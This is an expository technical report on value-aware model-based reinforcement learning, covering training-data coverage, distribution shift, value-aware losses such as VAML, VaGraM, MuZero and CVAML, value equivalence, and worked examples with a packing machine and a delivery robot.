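# Value-aware model-based reinforcement learning when the dynamics leave the training data

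## Models, values and the reach of the training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model, a function that predicts how its actions will affect its environment. It can then try actions on the model instead of in the real environment, where trials take time, cost money and sometimes break things.

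Engineers usually train the model to predict the next state or observation as accurately as possible. Murphy points out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that much of what a camera records has no bearing on reward, and that a model of limited size may use its capacity on the background and miss a small moving object that matters. A value-aware model only has to predict future reward correctly and can ignore the rest. The risk is that something it ignored begins to matter when the environment changes.

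### States, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. The dynamics $M(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing actions.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$. The return is the sum of all rewards, weighted in this way. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onward, and the agent's value function is a learned estimate of it. True values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

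$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

The expression in the large brackets is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

Take a packing machine that is either running or jammed. Running at normal speed earns 10 per period, and at the end of the period the machine is equally likely to be running or jammed. Clearing a jam takes one period and earns nothing, after which the machine runs again. With $\gamma = 0.5$, far lower than usual but easy to calculate with, the equation for the policy "always run at normal speed" becomes:

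$$V(\text{running}) = 10 + 0.5\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{running}) + 0.5\,V(\text{jammed})\,]$$
$$V(\text{jammed}) = 0 + 0.5\,V(\text{running})$$

The solution is 16 for the running machine and 8 for the jammed one.

Agents usually start from a guess rather than solve such equations directly. They repeatedly replace each value with the right-hand side of its equation, using their current estimates for the next states. Starting from 0 and 0, the estimates for the two states move to 10 and 0, then to 12.5 and 5, then to 14.375 and 6.25, approaching 16 and 8. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. With a table of values and the correct rewards and dynamics, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With neural networks and sampled data, this bound is no longer guaranteed, and Murphy warns that the estimates can diverge. Bootstrapping also spreads errors, so an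 inflated value for the running machine inflates the value of the jammed one.

To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, the agent replaces the average over actions with a maximum. The maximum picks the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is high by mistake.

### How an agent uses its model

In decision-time planning the agent searches through the model before every action. It imagines several courses of action from the current state, scores them, takes the first step of the best one, observes the real result and searches again. The cost of an exhaustive search grows exponentially with its depth, so the search has to stop after a few steps, and the value function then stands in for everything beyond them. A plan of $d$ steps receives the score

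$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^d\,V(s_d).$$

The last term, which comes from the value function, can make up most of a plan's score. If reward arrives at a steady rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, this term contributes about 95% of the score of a five-step plan. MuZero, a value-aware agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans this way, using a model that predicts rewards, values and promising actions.

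Background planning happens between decisions. The agent uses the model to produce rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps, and trains its policy on them so that it can later act without a search. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the practice of the leading model-based methods, in which a learned reward model scores the rollouts and the policy update does not use the real environment. The value function serves as a critic, which estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated. Dreamer, a family of agents that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, trains its policy and critic on rollouts, but its model learns to reconstruct observations and so is not value-aware. The older Dyna design trains the policy on both real and imagined experience,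 which partly protects it from the model's errors.

Murphy says an advantage of decision-time planning is that engineers can train a model on data without rewards and then use it to pursue any reward. This advantage is smaller if the search scores its final states with a value function that the agent learned under an earlier reward. A value-aware model may reduce it further, because the earlier reward also shaped what the model learned to predict.

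### Support and coverage

The support of the training data is the set of states, actions and next states that the data contains or could contain. Suppose the packing machine has a high-speed setting that its operators never use. High speed is then outside the support of their log, however long the log is. The operators don't know that this setting earns 11 per period and jams the machine every time.

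Coverage is a matter of degree: how well the data represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* contains a standard measure of it, which that 2021 paper calls single-policy concentrability. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on each pair of state and action, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the data that falls on that pair. The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is the smallest number for which

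$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi}$$

holds for every pair. A small coefficient means good coverage.

Suppose the log has 1,000 periods, with 666 at normal speed, 333 spent clearing jams and one at high speed. If the machine starts out running, the normal-speed policy spends 80% of its discounted time running and 20% clearing jams. Dividing these shares by the corresponding shares of the data gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.6, and the coefficient is the larger of the two, 1.2. The policy that always chooses high speed spends two thirds of its discounted time on an action that makes up a thousandth of the data, so its coefficient is about 667. High speed is in the support of the data but poorly covered. Without that one high-speed period, the coefficient would be infinite.

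Much of the theory assumes more than good coverage of one policy. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025), for example, assumes that the data covers the situations every policy would produce, which few real logs do. However, a ratio of frequencies can be too strict a measure of coverage, since a neural network may predict well for an unfamiliar state that resembles familiar ones. The measure in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore also depends on the class of functions that the agent uses to represent values.

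These measures come from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or factory logs. The agent cannot test actions that are missing from the data, so a mistaken estimate stays uncorrected, and bootstrapping spreads it to states that the data covers well. Many offline methods respond with conservatism, deliberately lowering the estimated value of whatever the data does not cover.

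### Two ways of leaving the support

A policy can leave the support of the training data even when the dynamics don't change. In the earlier example, with no high-speed trials in the log, the agent's model might predict the earnings at high speed correctly but also predict that the machine never jams. Planning with this model gives constant high speed a value of 22 and normal speed 16, so the agent switches to high speed. The true value of constant high speed is about 14.7, so the agent does worse than the operators it learned from. Optimisation favours actions whose value the model overestimates. If the model had instead underestimated high speed, the agent would have kept to normal speed and lost nothing.

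*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) separates two sources of this problem: the learned policy visits states and actions in different proportions from those in the data, and the data may lack some states and actions altogether. The difference in proportions is usually called "distribution shift", which can mislead newcomers because the environment has not changed.

A change in the environment can also take the agent outside the training data, even when the policy stays the same. For example, a bearing may wear out and cause the motor to overheat at normal speed. The agent is still doing what the operators always did, but it is now in a state that is not in the log.

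An agent that is allowed to act in the environment can correct the high-speed mistake with more experience. It will try the setting, record the jams and update its model, which is why Murphy recommends alternating between learning the model and learning the policy. But data from before the bearing wore out will not include an overheated motor, however much of it there is, unless the engineers also gathered data from more worn machines. Murphy draws a related distinction between generalising across the states of one environment and generalising across environments that differ in some hidden property, as the levels of a computer-generated video game do.

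The same gap appears in the mathematics. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on the difference between the expected return $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ that a learned model $\hat M$ predicts for a policy and the return $J_M(\pi)$ that the policy really earns:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

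$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The term $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ limits the model's average error on the states and actions of the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far the new policy departs from that one. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence between the policies becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Even when the new policy takes only actions that the old one also took, the guarantee can be weak, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

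The bound applies to learned models in general and depends on the error in their next-state predictions, so it is a poor guide to a value-aware model, which may give accurate values even when its next-state predictions are wrong. The bound also assumes that the policy will run under the dynamics that produced the data. If the dynamics change from $M$ to $M'$, the change adds a further error of up to $|J_M(\pi)-J_{M'}(\pi)|$, which cannot be bounded from the old data.

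### Reward shifts and dynamics shifts

A reward shift changes the reward function but not the dynamics, and a dynamics shift changes the dynamics but not the reward function. Either shift is in support if it leads the agent only to situations found in the data, and out of support otherwise. The packing machine, again with no high-speed trial in its log, can illustrate all four combinations.

| Shift | What changes | Result |
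|---|---|---|
| Reward, in support | All output loses 60% of its price | Normal speed remains best; the values of the two states fall from 16 and 8 to 6.4 and 3.2 |
| Reward, out of support | Earnings at high speed rise from 11 to 14 | High speed becomes best, with a value of 18.7, but the log has no example of it |
| Dynamics, in support | Wear raises the chance of a jam at normal speed from 0.5 to 0.8 | At normal speed the values fall to 14.3 and 7.1 |
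| Dynamics, out of support | The motor overheats | The agent enters a state for which it has no data |

The fall in price is the mildest case. A model of the dynamics remains correct, and once the agent learns that the prices have changed, a few rounds of Bellman updates fix the value function. Timor and colleagues proved that random reward errors that average to zero make one common method of policy training noisier without biasing it, but the errors from an outdated price list are always in the same direction.

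Wear leaves every state familiar but makes the model's jam probability wrong. An agent that continues at normal speed earns 14.3, but it would earn 14.7 at high speed, which jams the machine regardless of wear. The best response to a shift within the training data's support can therefore lie outside that support. The agent that fails to respond loses less than 3%, so a model can be badly wrong about a probability with little effect on what the agent earns.

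One widely used warning signal is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several models separately on the same data, starting each from different random settings, and measure the spread of their predictions. Plentiful data pushes the models towards the same prediction, but their predictions tend to differ where data is missing. For the packing machine, they might all predict a jam probability near 0.5 at normal speed but anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 at high speed. The spread measures uncertainty from missing data rather than the machine's randomness, since the models can all predict the same 0.5 probability. They can also all make the same error. After the wear sets in, they still predict a jam probability near 0.5, which is now wrong, but their disagreement stays as low as before.

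Which changes can a value-aware agent handle, meaning that it still earns nearly as much as the best policy for the changed environment, and what can its builders do about the others? A reward shift can be harder to handle than a dynamics shift, even though it leaves the dynamics as the agent learned them. On the packing machine, a bonus for speed sends the agent into states for which it has no data, while under heavy wear it loses almost nothing. Value-aware models give a further reason to check reward shifts, since they may omit exactly the details of the dynamics on which a new reward depends.

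## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

Engineers train a model by adjusting it to minimize a loss, a measure of its errors on the data. When the model is too small to get everything right, the choice of loss determines which errors remain. Researchers have proposed several value-aware losses since 2017.

### The case against predicting next states

The standard loss for a model $\hat M$ on $n$ recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$ is the negative log-likelihood:

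$$-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log \hat M(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

A maximum-likelihood model is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. If the model predicts a single next state plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, this is the same as minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded states.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a model with a higher likelihood does not always give better control. They named this problem objective mismatch because the model is trained to predict accurately, while the engineer wants a good policy.

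The packing machine shows that a model with a worse likelihood can predict value more accurately. Suppose that from the running state, at normal speed, the machine keeps running with probability 0.5, jams at the infeed with probability 0.3 and jams at the outfeed with probability 0.2. Either jam takes one period to clear, so both jammed states have the value 8. A model that gives the correct probability of running but puts every jam at the infeed has the worst possible likelihood, because it gives zero probability to outfeed jams that are in the log. It still predicts the correct average value for the next state, $0.5\times16+0.5\times8=12$. A model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16 for the same three outcomes has a likelihood close to the best possible, but it predicts an average of 12.8.

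### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to measure a model's error in a state and action by its effect on the average next value:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big|$$

The obstacle is that nobody knows the value function $V$ before the agent has a model to compute it with. Value-aware model learning, or VAML, therefore assumes the worst. It considers every function in the class $\mathcal F$ that the agent could use as a value function, and penalises the largest error that any of them would produce:

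$$\mathcal L_{\text{VAML}}(\hat M)=\frac1n\sum_i\ \sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\Big|V(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}\hat M(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V(s')\Big|^2$$

A model with accurate next-state probabilities also has a small VAML error, because the error in a state and action is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value in $\mathcal F$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions. But a model with a small VAML error can still predict next states badly. For example, if $\mathcal F$ contained only constant functions, every model would have an error of zero. If $\mathcal F$ instead contained every function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, the worst-case error would equal the Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the loss would contain almost nothing specific to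 the task.

The search for the worst function is practical when $\mathcal F$ contains only weighted sums of fixed features, but difficult for neural networks. In 2018 Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, removed it by looking at how an agent computes values. Value iteration repeats the Bellman update, and each round uses the dynamics only to average the current estimate $V_k$ over the next states. The model therefore only has to be right about $V_k$ in that round:

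$$\hat M_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\hat M}\ \frac1n\sum_i\Big|V_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}\hat M(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\Big|^2$$

In IterVAML, the agent uses $\hat M_{k+1}$ to compute $V_{k+1}$, then trains the model again for the new values. Farahmand proved that in each round the model's squared error is at most that of the best model in its class, plus a term that shrinks with the amount of data $n$, at a rate between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ depending on how complex the class is. The bound applies to the average error over the states and actions in the data, for one fixed value function, so it does not cover other value functions or states missing from the data.

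### The MuZero loss

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which trains the model and the value function together. MuZero has three networks. A representation network turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and produces a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network takes a hidden state and produces a value and a policy.

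One training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a moment $t$ in a recorded game and computes the hidden state from the observations up to that moment.
2. It runs the dynamics network for $K=5$ steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took.
3. At each step $k$ it reads off the predicted reward $r_t^k$, value $v_t^k$ and policy $p_t^k$.
4. It compares them with the reward $u_{t+k}$ that the agent received, a value target $z_{t+k}$, and the policy $\pi_{t+k}$ that a tree search recommended at the time.
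5. It adjusts all three networks to reduce the total error:

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. In board games the value target is the final result. In Atari games it is the sum of the next $n$ rewards plus a bootstrapped estimate $\nu$, which comes from the search:

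$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted hidden state with the actual next state, so the hidden states can leave out anything that does not help to predict rewards, values or the policy. Trained with this loss, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero, an earlier program, was given the rules of the game. MuZero also set a record on a set of 57 Atari games. These scores come from the environments MuZero trained in, so they do not measure how it responds to changed rules.

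### Values where the value function has no data

IterVAML had a theoretical guarantee but had not been tested in experiments. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao et al., 2022) tested it with neural networks and found a flaw in the loss. The loss scores a predicted next state using the value function's output for that state. An untrained model may predict states far from any in the data, where the value function has not been trained and its output is arbitrary. If that output happens to equal the correct value, the loss is zero and training does not correct the prediction.

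They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum, with a small neural network as the model. The network fitted the initial value function well. When they updated the value function, as every agent does during learning, the loss diverged. The model was predicting states that the pendulum cannot reach. The training data covered the pendulum's whole state space evenly, so more data would not have prevented the failure. A linear model trained with the same loss stayed stable.

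Their alternative, VaGraM, uses the value function only at recorded next states. Near such a state $s'_i$, the change in value is roughly the gradient of $V$ multiplied by the prediction error. For a model $f$ that predicts a single next state, this gives the loss

$$\sum_i\Big(\nabla V(s'_i)^{\top}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\big)\Big)^2.$$

This still allows errors in different dimensions to cancel. With a gradient of $(3,1)$ and a prediction error of $(1,-3)$, the loss is $(3-3)^2=0$. The same holds for an error of $(100,-300)$, which is much too large for the approximation. VaGraM therefore squares each dimension before adding:

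$$\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\Big)^2\big(f_j(s_i,a_i)-s'_{i,j}\big)^2$$

The error $(1,-3)$ now gives a loss of $9+9=18$. This loss is a squared error on the next state, with more weight on the dimensions the value is more sensitive to.

Voelcker and colleagues compared the VaGraM loss with maximum likelihood on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the usual model, an ensemble of networks with four layers of 200 units, the two losses performed alike. With the smallest networks, the maximum-likelihood agent could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while the VaGraM agent kept almost its full performance. They also added irrelevant dimensions to the observations. Both agents coped with five, and VaGraM did much better with 15. With 20, neither could reliably balance the robot. VaGraM therefore helped only when the model was too small for what it had to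 predict.

VaGraM solves the problem of untrained values only during model training. An agent that later plans with the model can still reach states on which its value function was never trained. The weights also depend on the current reward. If a state dimension has no effect on value, its weight is near zero, and the model may predict it badly without noticeably raising the loss.

### Value equivalence

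Which models would a perfect value-aware loss accept? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answered this with a definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$. A model with reward $\hat R$ and dynamics $\hat M$ is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same Bellman update in every state, for every $\pi\in\Pi$ and every $v\in\mathcal V$:

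$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat M(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big]$$

A model that is equivalent for some functions is also equivalent for all their linear combinations, called their span, because averages are linear. If a model predicts the correct averages of $v_1$ and $v_2$, it also predicts the correct average of $a v_1+b v_2$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$. Every model also predicts the correct average of every constant function, because its probabilities add up to one.

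On the packing machine with two kinds of jam, the values of running, infeed jam and outfeed jam are $(16, 8, 8)$. The model that puts all jams at the infeed remains equivalent if the price of all output falls by 60%, because this multiplies all three values by 0.4. If instead each period spent clearing an outfeed jam costs 5 in spoiled packages, the correct values are $(15.2, 7.6, 2.6)$, which no combination of the old values and a constant can produce. Even with the correct new reward, the model gives the running machine a value of 16, because it predicts no outfeed jams.

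Each new function outside the span removes some of the models that were equivalent before. With known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, Grimm and colleagues showed that the remaining models differ in at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

independent directions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. When $m=|A|$ and $k=|S|$ this is zero, and only the true dynamics are left. Policies are the easy part: one for each action, choosing that action everywhere, is enough. On the three-state machine, the values before and after the outfeed penalty, together with the constant that comes free, already determine all the probabilities. If the agent's class of models does not contain the true dynamics, however, a large enough set of functions leaves no equivalent model at all.

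Some simplification is therefore possible only if the functions are few. In that case, a value-aware loss can find an exactly equivalent model that maximum likelihood misses. Grimm and colleagues tested models of restricted capacity on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models mostly gave better policies than the maximum-likelihood ones, especially when capacity was tightly restricted.

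### Proper value equivalence

The definition above asks for more than planning needs, since it tests each policy on every function in the set, including the values of other policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

$$\hat V^{\pi}=V^{\pi}\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

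Many models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. All of them are sufficient for planning, because a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. This holds even if values only have to match for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. If even one deterministic policy is left out, the guarantee may not hold, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

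In a grid world of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model of this kind with diagonal moves that the real environment does not allow. The errors cancel, so every policy has the correct value. They also proved that if part of the state never affects the value of any policy in the set, an equivalent model can give that part any dynamics.

MuZero has a weaker guarantee. Under a smoothness assumption, minimising its loss also minimises the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that produced the data. To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their value functions and trained MuZero's model on these as well. This raised the median score over the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

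### Recovering the dynamics from values

How much an agent's values reveal about the dynamics became clearer in 2026. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that have no explicit model and learn only Q-values, the values of taking each action in each state. They trained each agent on one or more reward functions, which they call goals, and then asked which dynamics would be consistent with its Q-values. For goal $g$, with a reward that depends on the state the agent arrives in, the Bellman equation is

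$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_g(s')+\gamma V_g(s')\big].$$

Ordinary Q-learning takes the dynamics as given and learns the Q-values. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the dynamics until the Bellman equation holds. Each goal gives one equation for the unknown next-state probabilities.

In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, almost any single reward function is enough to identify the one state each action leads to, because it makes the bracketed term different for every state. A reward at a single point in a maze is an exception, since all states at the same distance from it have the same optimal value. Adding a little random noise to the reward removes such ties. In a stochastic environment, where an action can have several outcomes, almost any set of goals suffices if there are at least as many goals as states. One goal is not always enough. Letcher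 and colleagues constructed stochastic environments with four or more states in which even one goal's values for every policy at every discount factor do not determine the dynamics.

These theorems assume exact Q-values or small errors, but the method also worked with quite inaccurate Q-values. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on four target positions for its fingertip. Its Q-values had a normalised squared error of 0.57, but P-learning extracted dynamics from them with an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely in the extracted model was close to optimal at reaching a set joint velocity, although no training goal had involved velocity. Reacher is deterministic and small, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested very large environments. Their agents had no learned model to simplify, so they were not value-aware in this report's sense. The work suggests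 training value-aware agents on several different rewards as a precaution, because fewer wrong models would then fit all the values.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, found a similar effect inside a learned model of the Dreamer type, whose training also includes reconstructing observations. The task depended on four hidden quantities, and a prominent distraction competed with them for space in the model's state. The state explained 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model had to predict a single value, and 76.5% when it had to predict all four. The number of quantities that could be read from the state matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. When the quantities were plainly visible in every frame, reconstruction alone preserved them and a single reward was enough. The environment was artificial and the targets were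 linear, so the exact match may not carry over to real tasks.

### Losses that prefer the wrong model

So far the losses have compared averages. In practice an agent often draws one next state $\hat s'$ from its model and compares its value with that of one recorded next state $s'$. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, showed that this substitution can change which model has the lowest loss. For independent draws, the expected loss has three parts:

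$$\mathbb E\big[(V(\hat s')-V(s'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[V(\hat s')]-\mathbb E[V(s')]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[V(\hat s')]+\operatorname{Var}[V(s')]$$

IterVAML is meant to minimise the squared difference. The variance of the real values does not depend on the model, but the variance of the model's own values does, and it penalises a model for being random even when the environment is equally random. A loss is uncalibrated if a wrong model can minimise it even when the correct model is available.

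After wear, the original two-state packing machine has a 0.8 chance of a jam, while the values are still 16 and 8. Independent draws from the correct model and the real machine differ 32% of the time, each time by 8 in value, so the expected loss is $0.32\times64=20.5$. A model that always predicts a jam differs from the machine only 20% of the time and has an expected loss of 12.8. Training would therefore choose this model over the correct one.

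The correction subtracts the variance of the model's predicted values, estimated from at least two sampled next states. An agent can sample its model any number of times, whereas it usually has only one recorded outcome for each situation. The correct model's variance is 10.2, so its score falls to 10.2. The always-jamming model has no variance and stays at 12.8, so the correct model now has the lower score. Voelcker and colleagues call the corrected loss CVAML.

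MuZero's loss has a further problem if the model is random, because the loss also trains the value function. Suppose the model perfectly matches the original machine, which jams with probability 0.5. The model may sample "jammed" when the recorded machine kept running, and training then pulls the value of the jammed state towards 16. For predictions from the running state, the loss is lowest if both states have the value 12. Subtracting the variance only makes the average correct, so it does not fully fix this. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with CVAML and training the value function separately with an ordinary Bellman loss.

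MuZero's model is deterministic, so it avoids the variance term. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that a deterministic model can predict one-step average values correctly in a random environment if the states form a connected space and the value function is continuous. For example, if the next state is worth either 16 or 8 and the average is 12, some state must be worth exactly 12, and the model can predict that one. But that state may never occur, so the value function may have no data there, which is the problem VaGraM addresses.

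### Jiang's counterexamples

A correct one-step average is also not enough when later actions should depend on what has happened. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a two-step example. It uses a simplified MuZero loss that replays the recorded actions in the model and compares only the rewards.

The first action, whichever it is, leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In C, these rewards are reversed. In a third state, B, either action earns 1/2. A wrong model predicts that the first action always leads to B. The training data comes from random actions.

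| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state after the first action | A or C, half each | B |
| Predicted reward for the second action | 0 or 1, half each | always 1/2 |
| Expected squared error | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of going left in A and right in C | 1 | 1/2 |

The true model draws its state independently of the record, so its reward prediction is off by 1 half the time, for an average squared error of 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 1/2, for a squared error of 1/4, so it scores better however much data there is. Subtracting the variance of each model's predictions lowers the true model's score to 1/4, but the two models then tie because they predict the same average reward for every sequence of actions. A next-state loss would penalize the wrong model for predicting B, which never appears in the data. A real MuZero agent also has value and policy targets, which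 may help, but its deterministic model still cannot represent that A and C call for different actions after the same first move.

Jiang's other example is deterministic, and there the true model does have the lowest loss, but it is hard to find. The agent goes left or right in each of $H$ steps, and only the last action affects the reward, with left earning 1 and right earning 0. A wrong model keeps track of all past actions and makes the same predictions as the true model, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time. Under random actions, an episode reveals the error with probability $(1/2)^H$. For $H=20$ that is about one in a million, so a log of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including an episode that goes right every time. A planner that uses the wrong model would go right every time and receive 0 instead of the predicted 100.

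By the usual measure, this data has excellent coverage, with a coefficient of at most 2 for every policy. That is enough for maximum likelihood, which evaluates the model on each transition separately, but the reward loss needs data that covers whole action sequences. MuZero unrolls its model for only five steps. With two equally likely actions, any given five-step sequence would appear once in 32 attempts on average, but with the 18 actions of an Atari controller it would appear once in 1.9 million. MuZero may work so well on Atari anyway because neural networks can generalise between similar sequences, although nothing in the loss guarantees that they will.

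### Which loss to use

Maximum likelihood remains the best choice when the model is large enough to represent the dynamics and the data covers the states and actions that the agent will use. A small error in the next-state probabilities then limits the error in the value of a policy. Maximum likelihood training also does not depend on the reward, so the model remains usable when the reward changes. The squared error on a single predicted state is harder to justify. Jiang points out that it limits the value error if similar states have similar values, as in standard linear control problems. When the states are images, a prediction can have a small squared error and still be an image that the real system could never produce.

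Value-aware losses are worth the added complication when the model is too small or the observations contain a lot of irrelevant detail. VaGraM suits states whose dimensions have a fixed meaning, such as joint angles, and behaves much like a squared error when the model has spare capacity. Voelcker and colleagues left its extension to images for later work, because the dimensions that matter in an image change with the camera view. The MuZero loss has the strongest record in games. For continuous control, Voelcker and colleagues ran experiments in 2025 on simulated humanoids and dogs, where the IterVAML form with a separately trained value function did as well as the MuZero form or better. Calibration clearly helped the MuZero form on the humanoid and made less difference elsewhere. Stochastic models did better on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, while deterministic models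 did best on the humanoid.

Few current agents rely on a value loss alone. Many add an auxiliary loss that makes the model predict its own encoding of the next observation. If $\varphi$ is the encoder and $f$ the model, the added term is

$$\big\lVert f(\varphi(s),a)-\varphi(s')\big\rVert^2,$$

where training treats $\varphi(s')$ as a fixed target. This gives the model something to learn before the values are any good, which matters most when rewards are rare. On the humanoid tasks, Voelcker and colleagues found that IterVAML was stable without the auxiliary loss but learned almost nothing useful.

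The auxiliary loss and the value loss can conflict in a random environment. The auxiliary loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible next encodings, while the value loss is lowest when the predicted encoding has the average of their values. These two goals always agree only if the value function is linear in the encoding, apart from a constant. For example, if a machine is equally likely to be running (encoded as 1, with value 16) or jammed (encoded as 0, with value 8), the average encoding is 0.5 and the average value is 12. A neural network that gives the correct values at 1 and 0 need not give 12 at 0.5.

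A model trained to predict encodings may also lose the information that a value loss would discard, because the encoder is trained too. Jiang warns that in random environments a loss on predicted encodings favours encoders that drop whatever is hard to predict. An engineer who expects the reward to change has better reason to add a loss on the observations themselves or to train on several rewards, though both use some of the capacity that value-awareness was meant to save.

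## Working out which changes the agent can absorb

An engineer who knows how the environment might change can often work out beforehand whether the agent will still perform well. The calculation uses the simulation lemma, which shows how the model's single-step errors contribute to the error in a policy's predicted return.

### The bridge and the ferry landing

A delivery robot must choose between two routes. The safe road gives a reward of 6 immediately and ends the episode. The bridge leads to the far side with probability 0.9 and to a slip with probability 0.1. The far side is worth 10 and a slip is worth 0, so the bridge is worth $0.9\times10+0.1\times0=9$ and is the better choice. The example has no discounting ($\gamma=1$) because the episode is short.

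The map also contains a ferry landing, from which the robot can complete a different delivery worth 9. The bridge never leads there, but a model that predicts it always does still gives the bridge exactly the right value, so a value-aware loss does not penalize this prediction.

Continuous environments can contain such stand-ins, like the earlier state worth exactly 12 between outcomes worth 16 and 8. A Dreamer-type model learns the whole distribution of next states, so it has to represent the randomness instead. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) constructs the stand-in for one given value function, so the landing works as a stand-in only while its value equals the average value of the bridge's real outcomes.

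### The simulation lemma

Let $V^\pi$ be the true values of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat V^\pi$ its values in the model. Each satisfies a Bellman equation, one with the real dynamics $M$ and the other with the model's dynamics $\hat M$. If the model has the correct rewards, subtracting the second equation from the first removes them:

$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')-\sum_{s'}\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\hat V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

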